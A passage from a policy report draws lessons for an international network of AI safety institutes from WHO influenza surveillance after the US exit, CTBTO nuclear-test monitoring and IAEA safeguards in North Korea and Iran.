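The other centres could not easily have replaced CDC's contribution on influenza B. In the data for the September 2025 meeting, CDC found a higher proportion of B viruses that matched the vaccine poorly than the other centres did. Kondor told the FDA's advisers that the results differed mainly because the centres had different viruses to test. A new group, subclade C.3.1, was spreading in North America but still rare elsewhere. The experts left the B component unchanged that September. By February, C.3.1 viruses were also increasing in East Asia, and the experts switched to that subclade, choosing a virus from Pennsylvania for some vaccines and one from Tokyo for those made in eggs.

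The other centres can therefore repeat CDC's tests, but they depend on CDC for early information about North American viruses. Without CDC, the network would probably still have detected C.3.1, because it reached Japan, but perhaps too late for that meeting.

### Taking part without being a member

The February 2026 meeting was the first after the American exit took effect. About 50 scientists spent a week in Istanbul reviewing the data. Two weeks beforehand, the WHO was still not quite sure whether any Americans would join them. The Hill's *US participating in influenza vaccine meeting* (2026) quotes Van Kerkhove saying that the United States would take part "as far as I understand".

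CDC scientists did join, by video. The US health department told NPR that they would only provide expertise, share surveillance data and contribute to the scientific discussion. It added that their presence "does not change the U.S. position on withdrawing from the WHO".

The WHO invites laboratories and experts to these meetings, not member states as such, so it did not have to create a special status for the American participants. WHO (2026) lists the invitees to the September meeting as representatives of the collaborating centres, regulatory laboratories and National Influenza Centres, a few partner bodies and other experts. The February report names Kondor, representing the Atlanta laboratory, and Richard Webby, representing the Memphis laboratory, among its advisers. In April the WHO still counted both laboratories among its seven collaborating centres.

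American participation may still have shrunk. The February list of advisers includes nobody from the FDA, which had taken part the previous September, though the same report still names the agency as one of four suppliers of the reagents that manufacturers use to standardise vaccines. Someone from the FDA may have attended in another role, but a member's contribution can shrink one laboratory at a time while the country continues to take part.

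On 27 February the WHO recommended replacing all three viruses in the northern hemisphere flu vaccine. CIDRAP's *WHO updates all 3 viral strains* reports that two of the new choices came from samples taken in Missouri and Pennsylvania. Viruses from the US were still chosen this time, although Daniel Jernigan, who led CDC's work on emerging infections until August 2025, had worried that other countries would have little incentive to pick viruses that represented American outbreaks if the Americans took part only by video.

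Jernigan said the exchange was useful to both sides, because CDC sees viruses from all over the world and the other laboratories get its specialised tests. This is probably the main reason CDC came back. The FDA has traditionally followed the WHO's recommendations, so American vaccines depend on the network's data whether or not the US is a WHO member.

The next meeting opened on 21 September 2026, and the WHO announced its choices four days later. CIDRAP's *WHO selects viruses for 2027 southern hemisphere flu shots* lists the same viruses as in February, including the two American ones. The WHO invited all the collaborating centres, but CIDRAP's report does not mention whether scientists from Atlanta or Memphis attended.

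Since the order, CDC's participation has not matched US membership. The agency stopped communicating while the United States was still a member and took part after the country had left. A network that monitored only formal exits would have detected the problem a year late, then excluded a laboratory that was still contributing.

### Doubts about how long this can last

Jernigan told NPR that the recent rise in shipments "does not mean things are back to normal", because the WHO is still short of money. The rich countries' payments for their own samples are also a weak point, because they are voluntary and a government can stop them after any budget round.

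Another worry is the loss of American influence. Jernigan said that the data should decide which viruses go into the vaccine, but that conversations among the researchers in the room also matter. Ali Khan, a public health dean at the University of Nebraska, told NPR that the United States was losing influence in global health whether or not CDC attended. That is mostly a loss for the United States, but it becomes a problem for everyone if CDC's leaders conclude that the meetings are no longer worth the effort.

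Jernigan and Daskalakis both resigned in August 2025 and are hardly neutral about the administration they left. But they ran this work, and the danger Jernigan described to CIDRAP does not depend on anyone's politics. If the government stopped CDC from taking part, the other laboratories would lose CDC's work and CDC would lose theirs. The WHO can keep inviting CDC, but it cannot make the US government allow CDC to take part.

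### Where the weak point lay elsewhere

In early 2007, Indonesia, then among the countries worst hit by H5N1 bird flu, stopped sending H5N1 samples to the WHO's laboratories. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that poor countries gave their viruses away and companies in rich countries turned them into vaccines that the poor countries could not afford. Extra analysis centres would not have helped, because only Indonesia could supply the viruses then infecting its people.

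The dispute led the WHO's member states to adopt the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011, which covers viruses that might cause a pandemic but not ordinary seasonal ones. Laboratories share the viruses under a standard contract. Manufacturers that receive them commit to giving something back, such as a share of their vaccine in a pandemic, and companies that use the network also make yearly payments to support it. Kenya's position in the AI network resembles Indonesia's more than America's, because it contributes material without a documented right to reuse it. A second test leader would not solve the problem if Kenya stopped contributing, but a right to use the results might keep Kenya from stopping.

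In March 2025, the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, warned that the organization's measles and rubella network faced imminent shutdown because the United States was its only funder. The network has more than 700 laboratories, but having many laboratories gives little protection when they all rely on one funder. The seven influenza collaborating centres are better placed because their host countries provide much of their money. The Australian health department supports the one in Melbourne, for example, and the WHO says that WHO designation helps centres secure funding at home.

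California joined the WHO's Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network in January 2026, and Illinois joined soon after. The network's members are institutions such as health agencies and universities, so a state can belong even when its country has left the WHO. The states get outbreak warnings and contacts, but they can't replace CDC's national data or its reference laboratory. An AI network could likewise admit a university or a state agency from a country that had left. It would gain skilled testers, though probably not the early access to models that a national institute had negotiated.

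### What an AI network can copy

The influenza record supports having several centres that can do the same analysis, each funded by its own host. The International Network would then need at least three institutes able to lead each important kind of test. Britain and Singapore now each lead one kind alone. The institutes should sometimes test the same model to check that their results agree, and should also cover different languages and risks, as the influenza centres see different viruses. This duplication costs money and will look wasteful in years when nothing goes wrong.

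Extra centres help only if they can obtain what they are meant to test. Subclade K spread to every region of the world, so no government could have kept it from the other laboratories. Governments likewise cannot keep open-weight AI models from other institutes, but they could withhold closed ones, so adding institutes would not by itself secure pre-release testing.

The second choice is to invite institutes and experts to the technical work without requiring their governments to be members. The International Network could open each joint exercise to any institute that accepts its methods and confidentiality rules. CAISI could then keep testing with the others even if the United States left. A serious objection is that paying members may see less reason to pay if a country can stop paying and still get the results. The influenza system accepted that risk and received North American data and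 two vaccine viruses in return. It would be sensible to require an outside institute to contribute data or tests to each exercise whose detailed results it wants to see.

CAISI may also have less reason to stay than CDC did. CDC can't collect the world's influenza viruses by itself, whereas most of the leading closed models come from companies in CAISI's own country. The other institutes would need to offer something CAISI can't easily produce at home, perhaps reliable checks of model behaviour in Telugu or Kiswahili.

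The third choice is a small reserve for whichever shared step would stop first if a big funder left. For influenza, that step was shipping. In the AI network, it is more likely to be computing time for members that can't run models themselves, or wages for people who check answers in less common languages. Members that can afford to cover their own costs should do so from the start, so that the reserve goes to those that can't. The influenza system reached the same arrangement only after the money had gone, and doing so took about a year. A reserve that covers one year of the step most at risk would therefore be a reasonable starting point.

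## How seismic monitoring spreads its stations and data

A shortage of courier money slowed influenza laboratories because they have to ship viruses. The network that monitors nuclear explosions sends measurements, which cost little to copy, and a large explosion shakes instruments in many countries at once. The treaty behind this network has never entered into force. The United States has not ratified it, Russia has withdrawn its ratification, and several Russian stations once stopped sending data after a nuclear accident. The network still detected every test that North Korea declared. It has been much less successful at explaining weak signals that only one station recorded.

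### From a station to a shared bulletin

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. The CTBTO, based in Vienna, prepares for the treaty's entry into force. Its International Monitoring System is to have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, using four technologies. Seismometers record vibrations in the ground, hydroacoustic sensors record sound in the oceans, and infrasound sensors record sound in the air that is too low for people to hear. Radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles, and half of them are also to measure radioactive gases. The waves show when and where energy was released, but only the particles and gases are direct evidence of a nuclear explosion.

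The station counts below come from CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), and the shares of data received come from CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025).

| Stations | Planned | Certified by end of 2025 | Data received from certified stations, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | 45 | 88% |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | 110 | 84% |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 | 85% |
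| Infrasound | 60 | 54 | 98% |
| Radionuclide (particles) | 80 | 73 | 96% |
| All | 321 | 293 | |

Including the 14 certified laboratories, 307 of 337 facilities are certified. Work has not started on 13 of the stations. The last column shows that about an eighth of the data from certified primary seismic stations never arrived, which is a useful warning for anyone compiling a dependency table.

The stations send their data to Vienna in near real time, by satellite, cable and mobile networks. Computers there compare the average signal in a short window with the average in a longer one, and register an arrival when the ratio passes a threshold. They then look for places and times of origin that would explain the arrivals at different stations. Analysts check the resulting list and publish the Reviewed Event Bulletin. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026)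 reports that about 60% of the events in the bulletin start from the automatic list. Analysts find the others by other means, including searches from scratch.

All 187 signatories can get the raw records as well as the bulletin. This matters because the treaty leaves it to governments, not the organisation in Vienna, to decide whether an event was a nuclear test, as Osugi (2026) points out in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*. A government that distrusts the bulletin can repeat the analysis if it has its own experts. Seventeen states have set up or revived a national data centre for this purpose since 2022.

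Primary stations detect events, while auxiliary ones help refine the location and magnitude. The host country pays to run its auxiliary stations, and the common budget covers only the cost of sending and authenticating their data. As with influenza shipments, this arrangement works for countries that can afford it. Poorer countries have struggled to maintain their stations, so the European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan help. Two Indonesian stations resumed operating in 2025.

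### Why a few silent stations need not hide an event

A seismic event has four unknowns: latitude, longitude, depth and time. Each station that records it supplies at least an arrival time, so four good arrivals are enough in principle. Any more provide redundancy and average out errors. On 22 June 2020 the Vienna analysts located a magnitude 3.9 event in north-western China from 19 arrivals, and they could still have located it if several of those had been missing.

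Where the remaining stations are matters as much as how many remain. Suppose that waves travel at 8 km per second across a flat region, that the event's depth is known, and that each arrival time has a typical error of one second. Let *n* be the number of stations and *s* the sine of each station's compass bearing from the event, which is 1 for due east, 0 for due north or south and −1 for due west. If the stations are balanced between north and south, then:

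East–west error = 8 ÷ √(Σ*s*² − (Σ*s*)² ÷ *n*) km

With eight evenly spaced stations, Σ*s*² is 4 and Σ*s* is 0, so the error is 8 ÷ 2 = 4 km. If the three western stations stop sending data, Σ*s*² falls to 2 and Σ*s* rises to 2.41, and the error more than doubles to 8.8 km.

| Stations still transmitting | East–west error | North–south error |
|---|---|---|
| Eight, in all directions | 4 km | 4 km |
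| Five, in all directions | 5 km | 5 km |
| Five, from north through east to south | 9 km | 5 km |
| Three, to the north-east, east and south-east | 33 km | 8 km |

Losing three stations does little harm if the other five still surround the event. It does more harm if all three were to the west, because an event farther west that happened slightly earlier would produce almost the same arrival times at the eastern stations. Data from a western station would distinguish the two events, because the signal from the more westerly one would arrive there sooner.

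Losing stations can also raise the magnitude of the smallest event a network can detect. Suppose a network reports an event only when at least three stations detect it, and its five stations can detect events at a certain site down to magnitudes 3.0, 3.2, 3.4, 3.8 and 4.0. The network's limit is 3.4, the threshold of its third most sensitive station. Losing the two least sensitive stations leaves the limit at 3.4, but losing the two most sensitive raises it to 4.0, so an event would need to produce a signal four times as large to be reported.

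Some stations contribute far more to detection than others, so a simple count of stations doesn't show how much the network depends on its arrays. An array is a group of sensors whose combined signal stands out better from the noise. Kitov gives the theoretical gain as the square root of the number of sensors, so a 16-sensor array can detect a signal a quarter as strong as a single instrument in the same place could, though the gain is smaller in practice. *Low-magnitude seismic activity between the Kamchatka July 20 and July 29, 2025* (2026) counts 28 arrays in the primary network.

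### North Korea's six tests

North Korea has not signed the treaty and hosts none of its stations, but the system detected all six of the country's declared nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017 (CTBTO, 2026). The system has primary seismic stations in South Korea, Japan and China, whose relations with Pyongyang differ so much that they are unlikely to withhold data together. National networks recorded the tests too. Phelan (2026), in *North Korea's Underground Nuclear Tests Are Reactivating Dormant Earthquake Fault Lines*, notes that the US Geological Survey measured the last one at magnitude 6.3.

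This is good evidence that the system can find explosions above its stated limit of about 500 tonnes of TNT, or 3% of the Hiroshima bomb, but weak evidence about smaller ones. Small events near the North Korean site are also becoming harder to interpret. Scientists have recorded 1,399 local earthquakes since the tests began, according to Phelan, and analysts would have to distinguish a small seventh test from those.

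### Running a network without its treaty

The treaty enters into force only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine have not. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia became the ninth in 2023 when it revoked its ratification. *Tried and tested* (Ajudeonu, Albalawi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Russian officials said they wanted to restore "strategic parity" with Washington. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. In 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution supporting the treaty for the first time, and no other country joined it.

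The network could carry on because its operation doesn't depend on ratification. In November 1996 the signatories set up a Preparatory Commission to have the monitoring ready when the treaty takes effect. The only convincing way to do this was to build and run the stations, so the Commission now has 340 staff and had a budget of $139 million in 2025. CTBTO also makes separate agreements with the host countries on matters such as maintenance, customs and taxes. Fifty of the 89 hosts have signed one.

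A government can therefore turn against the treaty without disrupting its stations, as Russia has done. In 2025 the CTBTO trained Russian station operators at Dubna, near Moscow, and worked on replacing equipment at Norilsk, Peleduy and Bilibino. The United States has also kept building. In April 2026 the CTBTO announced that an infrasound station in Antarctica had brought the country close to finishing its share of the system. However, US contributions for 2026 were still pending in August, according to SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026).

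The main effect of the missing ratifications is that nobody can request an on-site inspection to follow up on a suspicious signal until the treaty is in force.

### The stations that stopped after Nyonoksa

On 8 August 2019 an explosion during a rocket engine test near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed at least five people and briefly raised radiation levels. Four of the system's stations recorded an event at the same time, The Moscow Times (2019) reported. On 10 August the two Russian radionuclide stations nearest the site, Dubna and Kirov, stopped transmitting. Russian officials told the CTBTO that they had "communication and network issues", according to The Fiji Times. Stations farther east then stopped transmitting too. Press reports name Zalesovo, Bilibino and Peleduy, but differ on whether four or five of Russia's seven radionuclide stations stopped in total. By 20 August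 Peleduy and Bilibino were working again, RFE/RL reported.

There are reasons to suspect that Russia switched the stations off. The Defence Ministry operates them and had conducted the failed test, according to Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country’s August 8 nuclear blast* (2019). A simulation published by Lassina Zerbo, then head of CTBTO, showed the plume reaching Dubna and Kirov on 10 and 11 August. Michael Schöppner, a scientist in Vienna who worked closely with CTBTO, says in DW's *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* that the pattern could indicate that the stations downwind of the site were deliberately shut down.

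Arms Control Wonk's *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (2019) considers whether the outages were a coincidence. That looks unlikely on a rough calculation. If each of the seven stations were out of action 4.5% of the time, the average for 2024, and they failed independently, four or more would be down together on about one day in 8,000. But a fault in a shared communications link could cut off several stations at once, which is roughly what Russia said had happened. The evidence favours a deliberate shutdown but doesn't prove it.

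Stations in other countries could only partly make up for the loss. Seismic and sound waves crossed the border, so Russia could not have hidden the time of the explosion by switching off its own equipment. But a station can detect radioactive particles only if the particles drift to its filter, and Zerbo's model showed the cloud passing almost entirely over Russia. The silent stations were therefore best placed to catch isotopes that might have revealed what kind of device had failed.

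### The argument over 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had hidden it by decoupling, or setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic waves. Eleven days later another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event from China's Lop Nur test site. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) quotes Yeaw as seeing "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion". China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests.

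On 6 February, CTBTO said that its system had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at that time. On 17 February, CTBTO (2026) added that the system had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart. They were far below the 500-tonne limit, and CTBTO could not confidently assess their cause from these data alone. The two statements are compatible, since a signal can be too weak to classify, but Osugi finds it unclear why CTBTO did not mention the events in the first.

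Specialists disagree about how much one weak record can prove. SWP, a German foreign policy institute, thinks Germany should take the American claim seriously. It argues that the two signals resemble neither an earthquake nor a typical mining blast, and that the second could be the cavity collapsing. It cites an American estimate of 10 tons for an explosion in direct contact with the rock. Setting off the explosion in a cavity, known as decoupling, can weaken the signal by a factor of 20 to 40. The true yield would then be 200 to 400 tons, which SWP considers too much for a permitted chemical experiment.

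That calculation assumes there was a cavity, so it is not evidence for one. Without decoupling, the explosion's yield would have been only about 10 tons, if it was an explosion at all. The Norwegian seismological institute NORSAR found that the compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, as they can be after an explosion. But natural earthquakes can look the same when only one good station records them, and NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the claim (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*).

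The location is uncertain too. SWP places the event beneath the test site, but CTBTO's coordinates for the two signals are about 60 km apart and, by Osugi's account, more than 100 km from the site. NORSAR says nobody can fix the position precisely from a single station. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* reports that satellite images did not settle the matter either.

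Kitov searched the shared records from 21 to 23 June for signals resembling those of known earlier events and found 30 candidate events in the region, where the official bulletin lists one. Most occurred during the hours when mines and other industrial sites operate, and analysts would still have to check them. Vienna's data evidently contain more than its bulletin does, but a single faint signal is hard to interpret in a region with so many small blasts and tremors.

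Because the data were shared, NORSAR could publish its own analysis two days after Yeaw's talk, and governments didn't have to rely on Washington's account. To learn more, they would need the treaty's other tools, such as formal requests for clarification and on-site inspections. They might also need any secret intelligence the United States holds, though Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether there was any. Better calibration may eventually lower the detection limit. In September 2026 the US government set off an underground chemical explosion to improve its detection of small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect* (2026). Even with a very sensitive network, governments could still disagree about a signal from one direction.

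### Two earlier ways to build common methods

In the late 1950s, American officials discussing a nuclear test ban had too few comparable seismic records to judge how well anyone could monitor one. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, therefore paid for the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network, which grew during the 1960s to about 120 stations in some 60 countries, all with the same instruments. Local universities and observatories ran the stations and mailed their photographic records to the United States, which microfilmed them and sold copies cheaply to any scientist who asked.

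The network was a scientific success, and its earthquake maps helped establish the theory of plate tectonics. But ARPA stopped paying for it in the late 1960s. The civilian agencies that took over had smaller budgets. They did not maintain every station properly, and they converted only a few to digital recording. The network shrank and eventually closed. Its records outlasted the stations, and in 2014 Jon Peterson and Charles Hutt of the US Geological Survey published a guide for people using them.

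The disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts in 1976. The group began by working on methods and left each country to provide its own stations. Experts from both sides of the Cold War and from neutral countries took part, although no test-ban treaty was yet under negotiation. Ola Dahlman, who chaired the group for many years, tells its history with Svein Mykkeltveit and Hein Haak in *Nuclear Test Ban* (2009).

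The group held three large technical tests. In 1984, 37 countries exchanged basic measurements such as arrival times over the telecommunication circuits of the world's weather services. In 1991 they exchanged full recordings and sent them to four experimental centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington. Keeping four centres consistent was cumbersome, so the test that began in 1995 used a single centre near Washington, which became the prototype for the one in Vienna. The diplomats who finished the treaty in 1996 could adopt a design that seismologists had already tested.

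The AI institutes' joint testing exercises are more like this group than the American network, since each institute brings its own staff and money. That is encouraging, because the group kept working through two decades of political change without a treaty. But its first two tests lasted only weeks. They show that rivals can agree on methods, which is easier than providing a service every day for years, as the American network did while its sponsor paid.

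### Formats that let networks replace each other's data

A lost station is easier to replace if other networks record data in the same format. The International Federation of Digital Seismograph Networks, a voluntary association of network operators, maintains open formats for this. In the most common one, miniSEED, each block of measurements starts with a short header giving the network, station, channel, start time and sampling rate. A separate StationXML file describes the instrument, and outsiders need that description to convert the raw numbers into ground motion.

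SeedLink, a protocol for streaming seismic records, lets users resume a stream where it stopped if their connection breaks. The volume of data that users retrieved through CTBTO's SeedLink service tripled between 2024 and the end of 2025, to 1.8 terabytes a month. CTBTO also gives national data centres software that combines its records with those of local stations and other global networks. If one source stops supplying data, an analyst can add another without rewriting programs.

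The treaty system sends its records to the signatories in an open format, but outside researchers usually need a contract to use them. There were 28 such contracts at the end of 2025.

AI test results need the equivalent of both files. A pass rate without the prompts, model version, tool settings and scoring rules is like seismometer readings without the instrument description. If each institute published these details in one agreed format, another institute could continue a test series after the original tester had left.

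### What distribution protects against

Spreading stations among many hosts protects a network against breakdowns and against any one government that turns hostile. Sending everyone the raw records also protects it against mistakes or political pressure at the centre. Because data are due every day, CTBTO knew within days that the Dubna and Kirov stations had stopped sending data, whereas the AI institutes might need months to notice that a member had stopped contributing. A fixed schedule for sharing results would give them some of the same warning with almost no extra effort.

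Spreading stations out protects a network much less when several of them share a weakness. Russia's radionuclide stations were thousands of kilometres apart, but one ministry ran them all. Several AI institutes that reach a model through the same company or cloud provider are no more independent than those stations were.

Gaps in coverage are hardest to fill inside the country being monitored, because that country controls the nearest instruments. The old American network had no stations in the Soviet Union or China, the two countries whose tests most interested its sponsor. Distant stations can compensate when an explosion is large, but not when it is small or when the evidence is airborne particles that never leave the country.

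AI institutes face a more severe version of this problem, because an unreleased closed model gives off nothing that outsiders could measure. If the US government stopped American developers from sharing such a model, institutes abroad could not evaluate it, no matter how many there were.

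## Writing exit terms and keeping records, with the cases of North Korea and Iran

Seismometers abroad can record a large nuclear explosion without the responsible country's cooperation, but inspectors can weigh the uranium in a locked store only if its owner lets them in. North Korea shut inspectors out by stages and left the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Iran has shut them out of nearly all its nuclear sites while remaining a party. Safeguards did not survive in either country, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) cannot say how much bomb material either one has or where it is. The agency still works in more than 180 other states, but it had no substitute for the access that only these two governments could give. Their cases are the best evidence on which exit terms still help once a government has stopped cooperating.

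### How safeguards work and how knowledge decays

Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any and accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. Each state reports what it has and gives the IAEA the design of every nuclear facility. Inspectors visit to count, weigh and sample the material. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved it.

The basic agreement mainly covers places the state has declared. Iraq had one from 1972 and still ran a secret weapons programme. In response, the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol in 1997, which gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it (Carnegie Endowment, 2018).

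Inspectors have "continuity of knowledge" while they hold an unbroken record of the nuclear material. Al-Monitor (2026) explains that they lose track of the material if they go too long without checking it. Suppose that inspectors count 400 kg of enriched uranium in a store and then lose access. If a nearby plant can add up to 10 kg a month and staff can remove up to 20 kg a month, then after *n* months the store may hold anything from 400 − 20*n* to 400 + 10*n* kg.

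| Months without access | Possible stock in the store | Amount that could be hidden elsewhere if inspectors return and count 400 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 kg | 0 kg |
| 1 | 380–410 kg | up to 10 kg |
| 6 | 280–460 kg | up to 60 kg |
| 12 | 160–520 kg | up to 120 kg |
| 18 | 40–580 kg | up to 180 kg |

If the inspectors return after a year and again count exactly 400 kg, the original stock may be untouched, or the plant may have made 120 kg while someone removed 120 kg. The new count shows only what is in the store now. To reconstruct the missing year, inspectors would need other evidence, such as operating logs or traces on the equipment.

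If a state diverts a "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for one bomb, the IAEA aims to detect it within one month. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) warns that the longer a stock goes uninspected, the greater the risk that the agency cannot vouch for it.

AI institutes have a similar problem with closed models, because a developer can change a model without changing its name. They can tell whether a test from January applies to the model people use in June only if someone has recorded which version was running on each date. Open-weight models are easier to check, because anyone who kept the original file can confirm that a copy is identical and run the test again, even after years without contact.

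### The treaty's exit rule

A state may leave the NPT if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other parties and to the UN Security Council, and the notice must describe those events.

Most of this wording comes from the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Nielsen and Simpson (2004) show that the NPT's drafters added the notice to the Security Council and the statement of reasons, apparently to make leaving harder. Bunn and Timerbaev, who negotiated the NPT for the United States and the Soviet Union, trace the clause back to a British and American draft of the 1963 treaty. That draft listed the reasons that would justify leaving, including another party's breach. The text that Moscow accepted has no such list.

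A departing state has to give reasons, but nobody has the power to reject them. The clause mainly gives the other parties three months to bargain or prepare.

### How North Korea left

In 1992 IAEA inspectors took samples in North Korea that suggested it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The agency asked to inspect two suspect sites. On 12 March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, citing this request and the Team Spirit military exercise. It suspended the decision on 11 June, one day before its exit would have taken effect. According to *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011), it did so after talks with the United States, and accepted normal inspection of the seven sites it had declared.

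In spring 1994 North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its Yongbyon reactor without letting inspectors set aside the ones they needed. Inspectors could have used each rod's position and radioactivity to tell how long it had been in the reactor, and so whether an earlier load of fuel was missing. They could still count the rods afterward, but they could no longer work out the reactor's history.

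North Korea left the IAEA on 13 June 1994. Its safeguards agreement remained in force because it depended on membership in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, not the agency. That October, North Korea signed the Agreed Framework with the United States, promising to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze.

The deal collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. In December North Korea broke the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993. Bunn and Timerbaev object that the 1993 notice did not contain the reasons North Korea gave in 2003. The other parties have never agreed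 whether the exit was valid.

Ford points out in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* that both of North Korea's withdrawal announcements followed evidence of undeclared nuclear work. The IAEA's board referred the matter to the Security Council in February 2003, but the Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year of the first North Korean nuclear test. The Carnegie Endowment calls it disturbing that states adopted no remedy after 2003 comparable to the protocol that followed the Iraqi case.

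Inspectors returned in July 2007 under a new agreement among six countries. They confirmed that North Korea had shut down the main plants at Yongbyon, and they put seals and cameras back. This was a special arrangement for those plants, much narrower than full safeguards, and it did not let inspectors reconstruct what had happened since 2002. It lasted 21 months, until April 2009, when North Korea expelled the inspectors again after the Security Council condemned its rocket launch, and they have not returned since.

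### What satellite images can replace

Since 2009 the IAEA has monitored North Korea with satellite images and published material. The images show construction well. AFP's *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) reports that the IAEA could date an extension at Yongbyon to within weeks, with work beginning in mid-September 2026 and the outside complete by late October. Analysts can also tell when a reactor is running, partly from the steam and warm water it gives off.

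Outside analysts have much more trouble seeing what happens indoors than outdoors. In November 2010 North Korea showed the visiting American physicist Siegfried Hecker a hall full of new centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. It had put them in an existing building at Yongbyon that inspectors had monitored until 19 months earlier, and no outside analyst had publicly identified the plant.

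A 2026 discovery shows how much the method depends on luck. The IAEA identified a new two-storey building at Yongbyon as the site's second enrichment plant. ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA* (2026) explains that the agency compared satellite images with state media photographs of Kim Jong Un's visit in June, which showed centrifuges on both floors. The building could hold up to 28 cascades (linked groups of centrifuges). Reuters' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026) adds that an enlarged annex at another site, Kangson, had started operating. Without the photographs, the agency would have suspected, but not known, that the Yongbyon building was an enrichment plant. Even with them, it can only estimate how much uranium the plant produces.

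The nearest equivalent for AI institutes is to test a closed model after its release, through the service customers use. These tests can reveal much about how the model behaves, but they come too late to influence the release.

### Replacing a panel that Russia ended

From 2009 a panel of experts also reported to the Security Council on how North Korea evaded UN sanctions. The Council had to renew the panel's mandate every year. On 28 March 2024, 13 of the 15 members voted to renew it and China abstained, but Russia vetoed the renewal. The panel's work ended on 30 April.

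In October 2024 eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to take over the reporting. Its first report, on military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, appeared in May 2025. Reporting had lapsed for about 13 months, similar to the year that influenza laboratories needed to restore their shipments.

The eleven countries could replace the panel because much of its evidence, such as ship movements and intelligence, came from governments like their own. But their reports lack the panel's standing because they are not UN documents and neither Russia nor China takes part. A government that dislikes the findings can therefore more easily dismiss them as partisan.

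The UN panel monitoring sanctions on North Korea ended in large part because of its voting rule. Its mandate expired unless the Security Council voted to renew it, so one veto was enough to end it. If the mandate had run until the Council voted to end it, Russia would have needed nine votes and no veto from the other permanent members. A network for testing AI can avoid this problem by letting willing members continue joint work without the whole group's approval.

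### How the IAEA lost track of Iran's uranium

Iran's safeguards agreement has been in force since 1974. The IAEA lost its access in stages, and other governments caused some of those losses.

| Date | Event | What the IAEA lost |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol | Wider access, including to centrifuge workshops |
| June 2022 | Iran removed 27 cameras | The video record of centrifuge production and other work |
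| June 2025 | Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites | All inspections at first, and the bombed sites ever since |
| July 2025 | Iran passed a law suspending cooperation | Routine access to undamaged sites |
| November 2025 | Iran ended an agreement on resuming inspections | The agreed route back to the bombed sites |
| February 2026 | The United States and Israel attacked again | All inspections until June, and later all except those at one power plant |

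For more than a year after February 2021, some IAEA cameras in Iran kept running, but Iran withheld the recordings from the agency. It offered to release them if the parties revived the 2015 nuclear deal, but they never did. The test-ban network avoids this weakness by transmitting its data live.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. The same day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that day. The IAEA (2025) says it halted its work for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement. Nobody from the agency has ever seen the plant. The agency does not know its exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to a November report quoted in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

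The IAEA told Iran that it could not suspend the safeguards agreement under any circumstances. In September 2025 the two sides agreed in Cairo on steps for resuming inspections. Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding details of Iran's uranium stock. Inspectors continued to visit undamaged sites for a time, and by late February 2026 they had been to every undamaged plant at least once, apart from a power station in early construction.

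The next war started on 28 February, and a ceasefire followed on 8 April, Rudaw reports. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, and Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, expected inspections to resume, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Five months later inspectors were still visiting only the Bushehr power plant. Their latest visit was on 12–15 September, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

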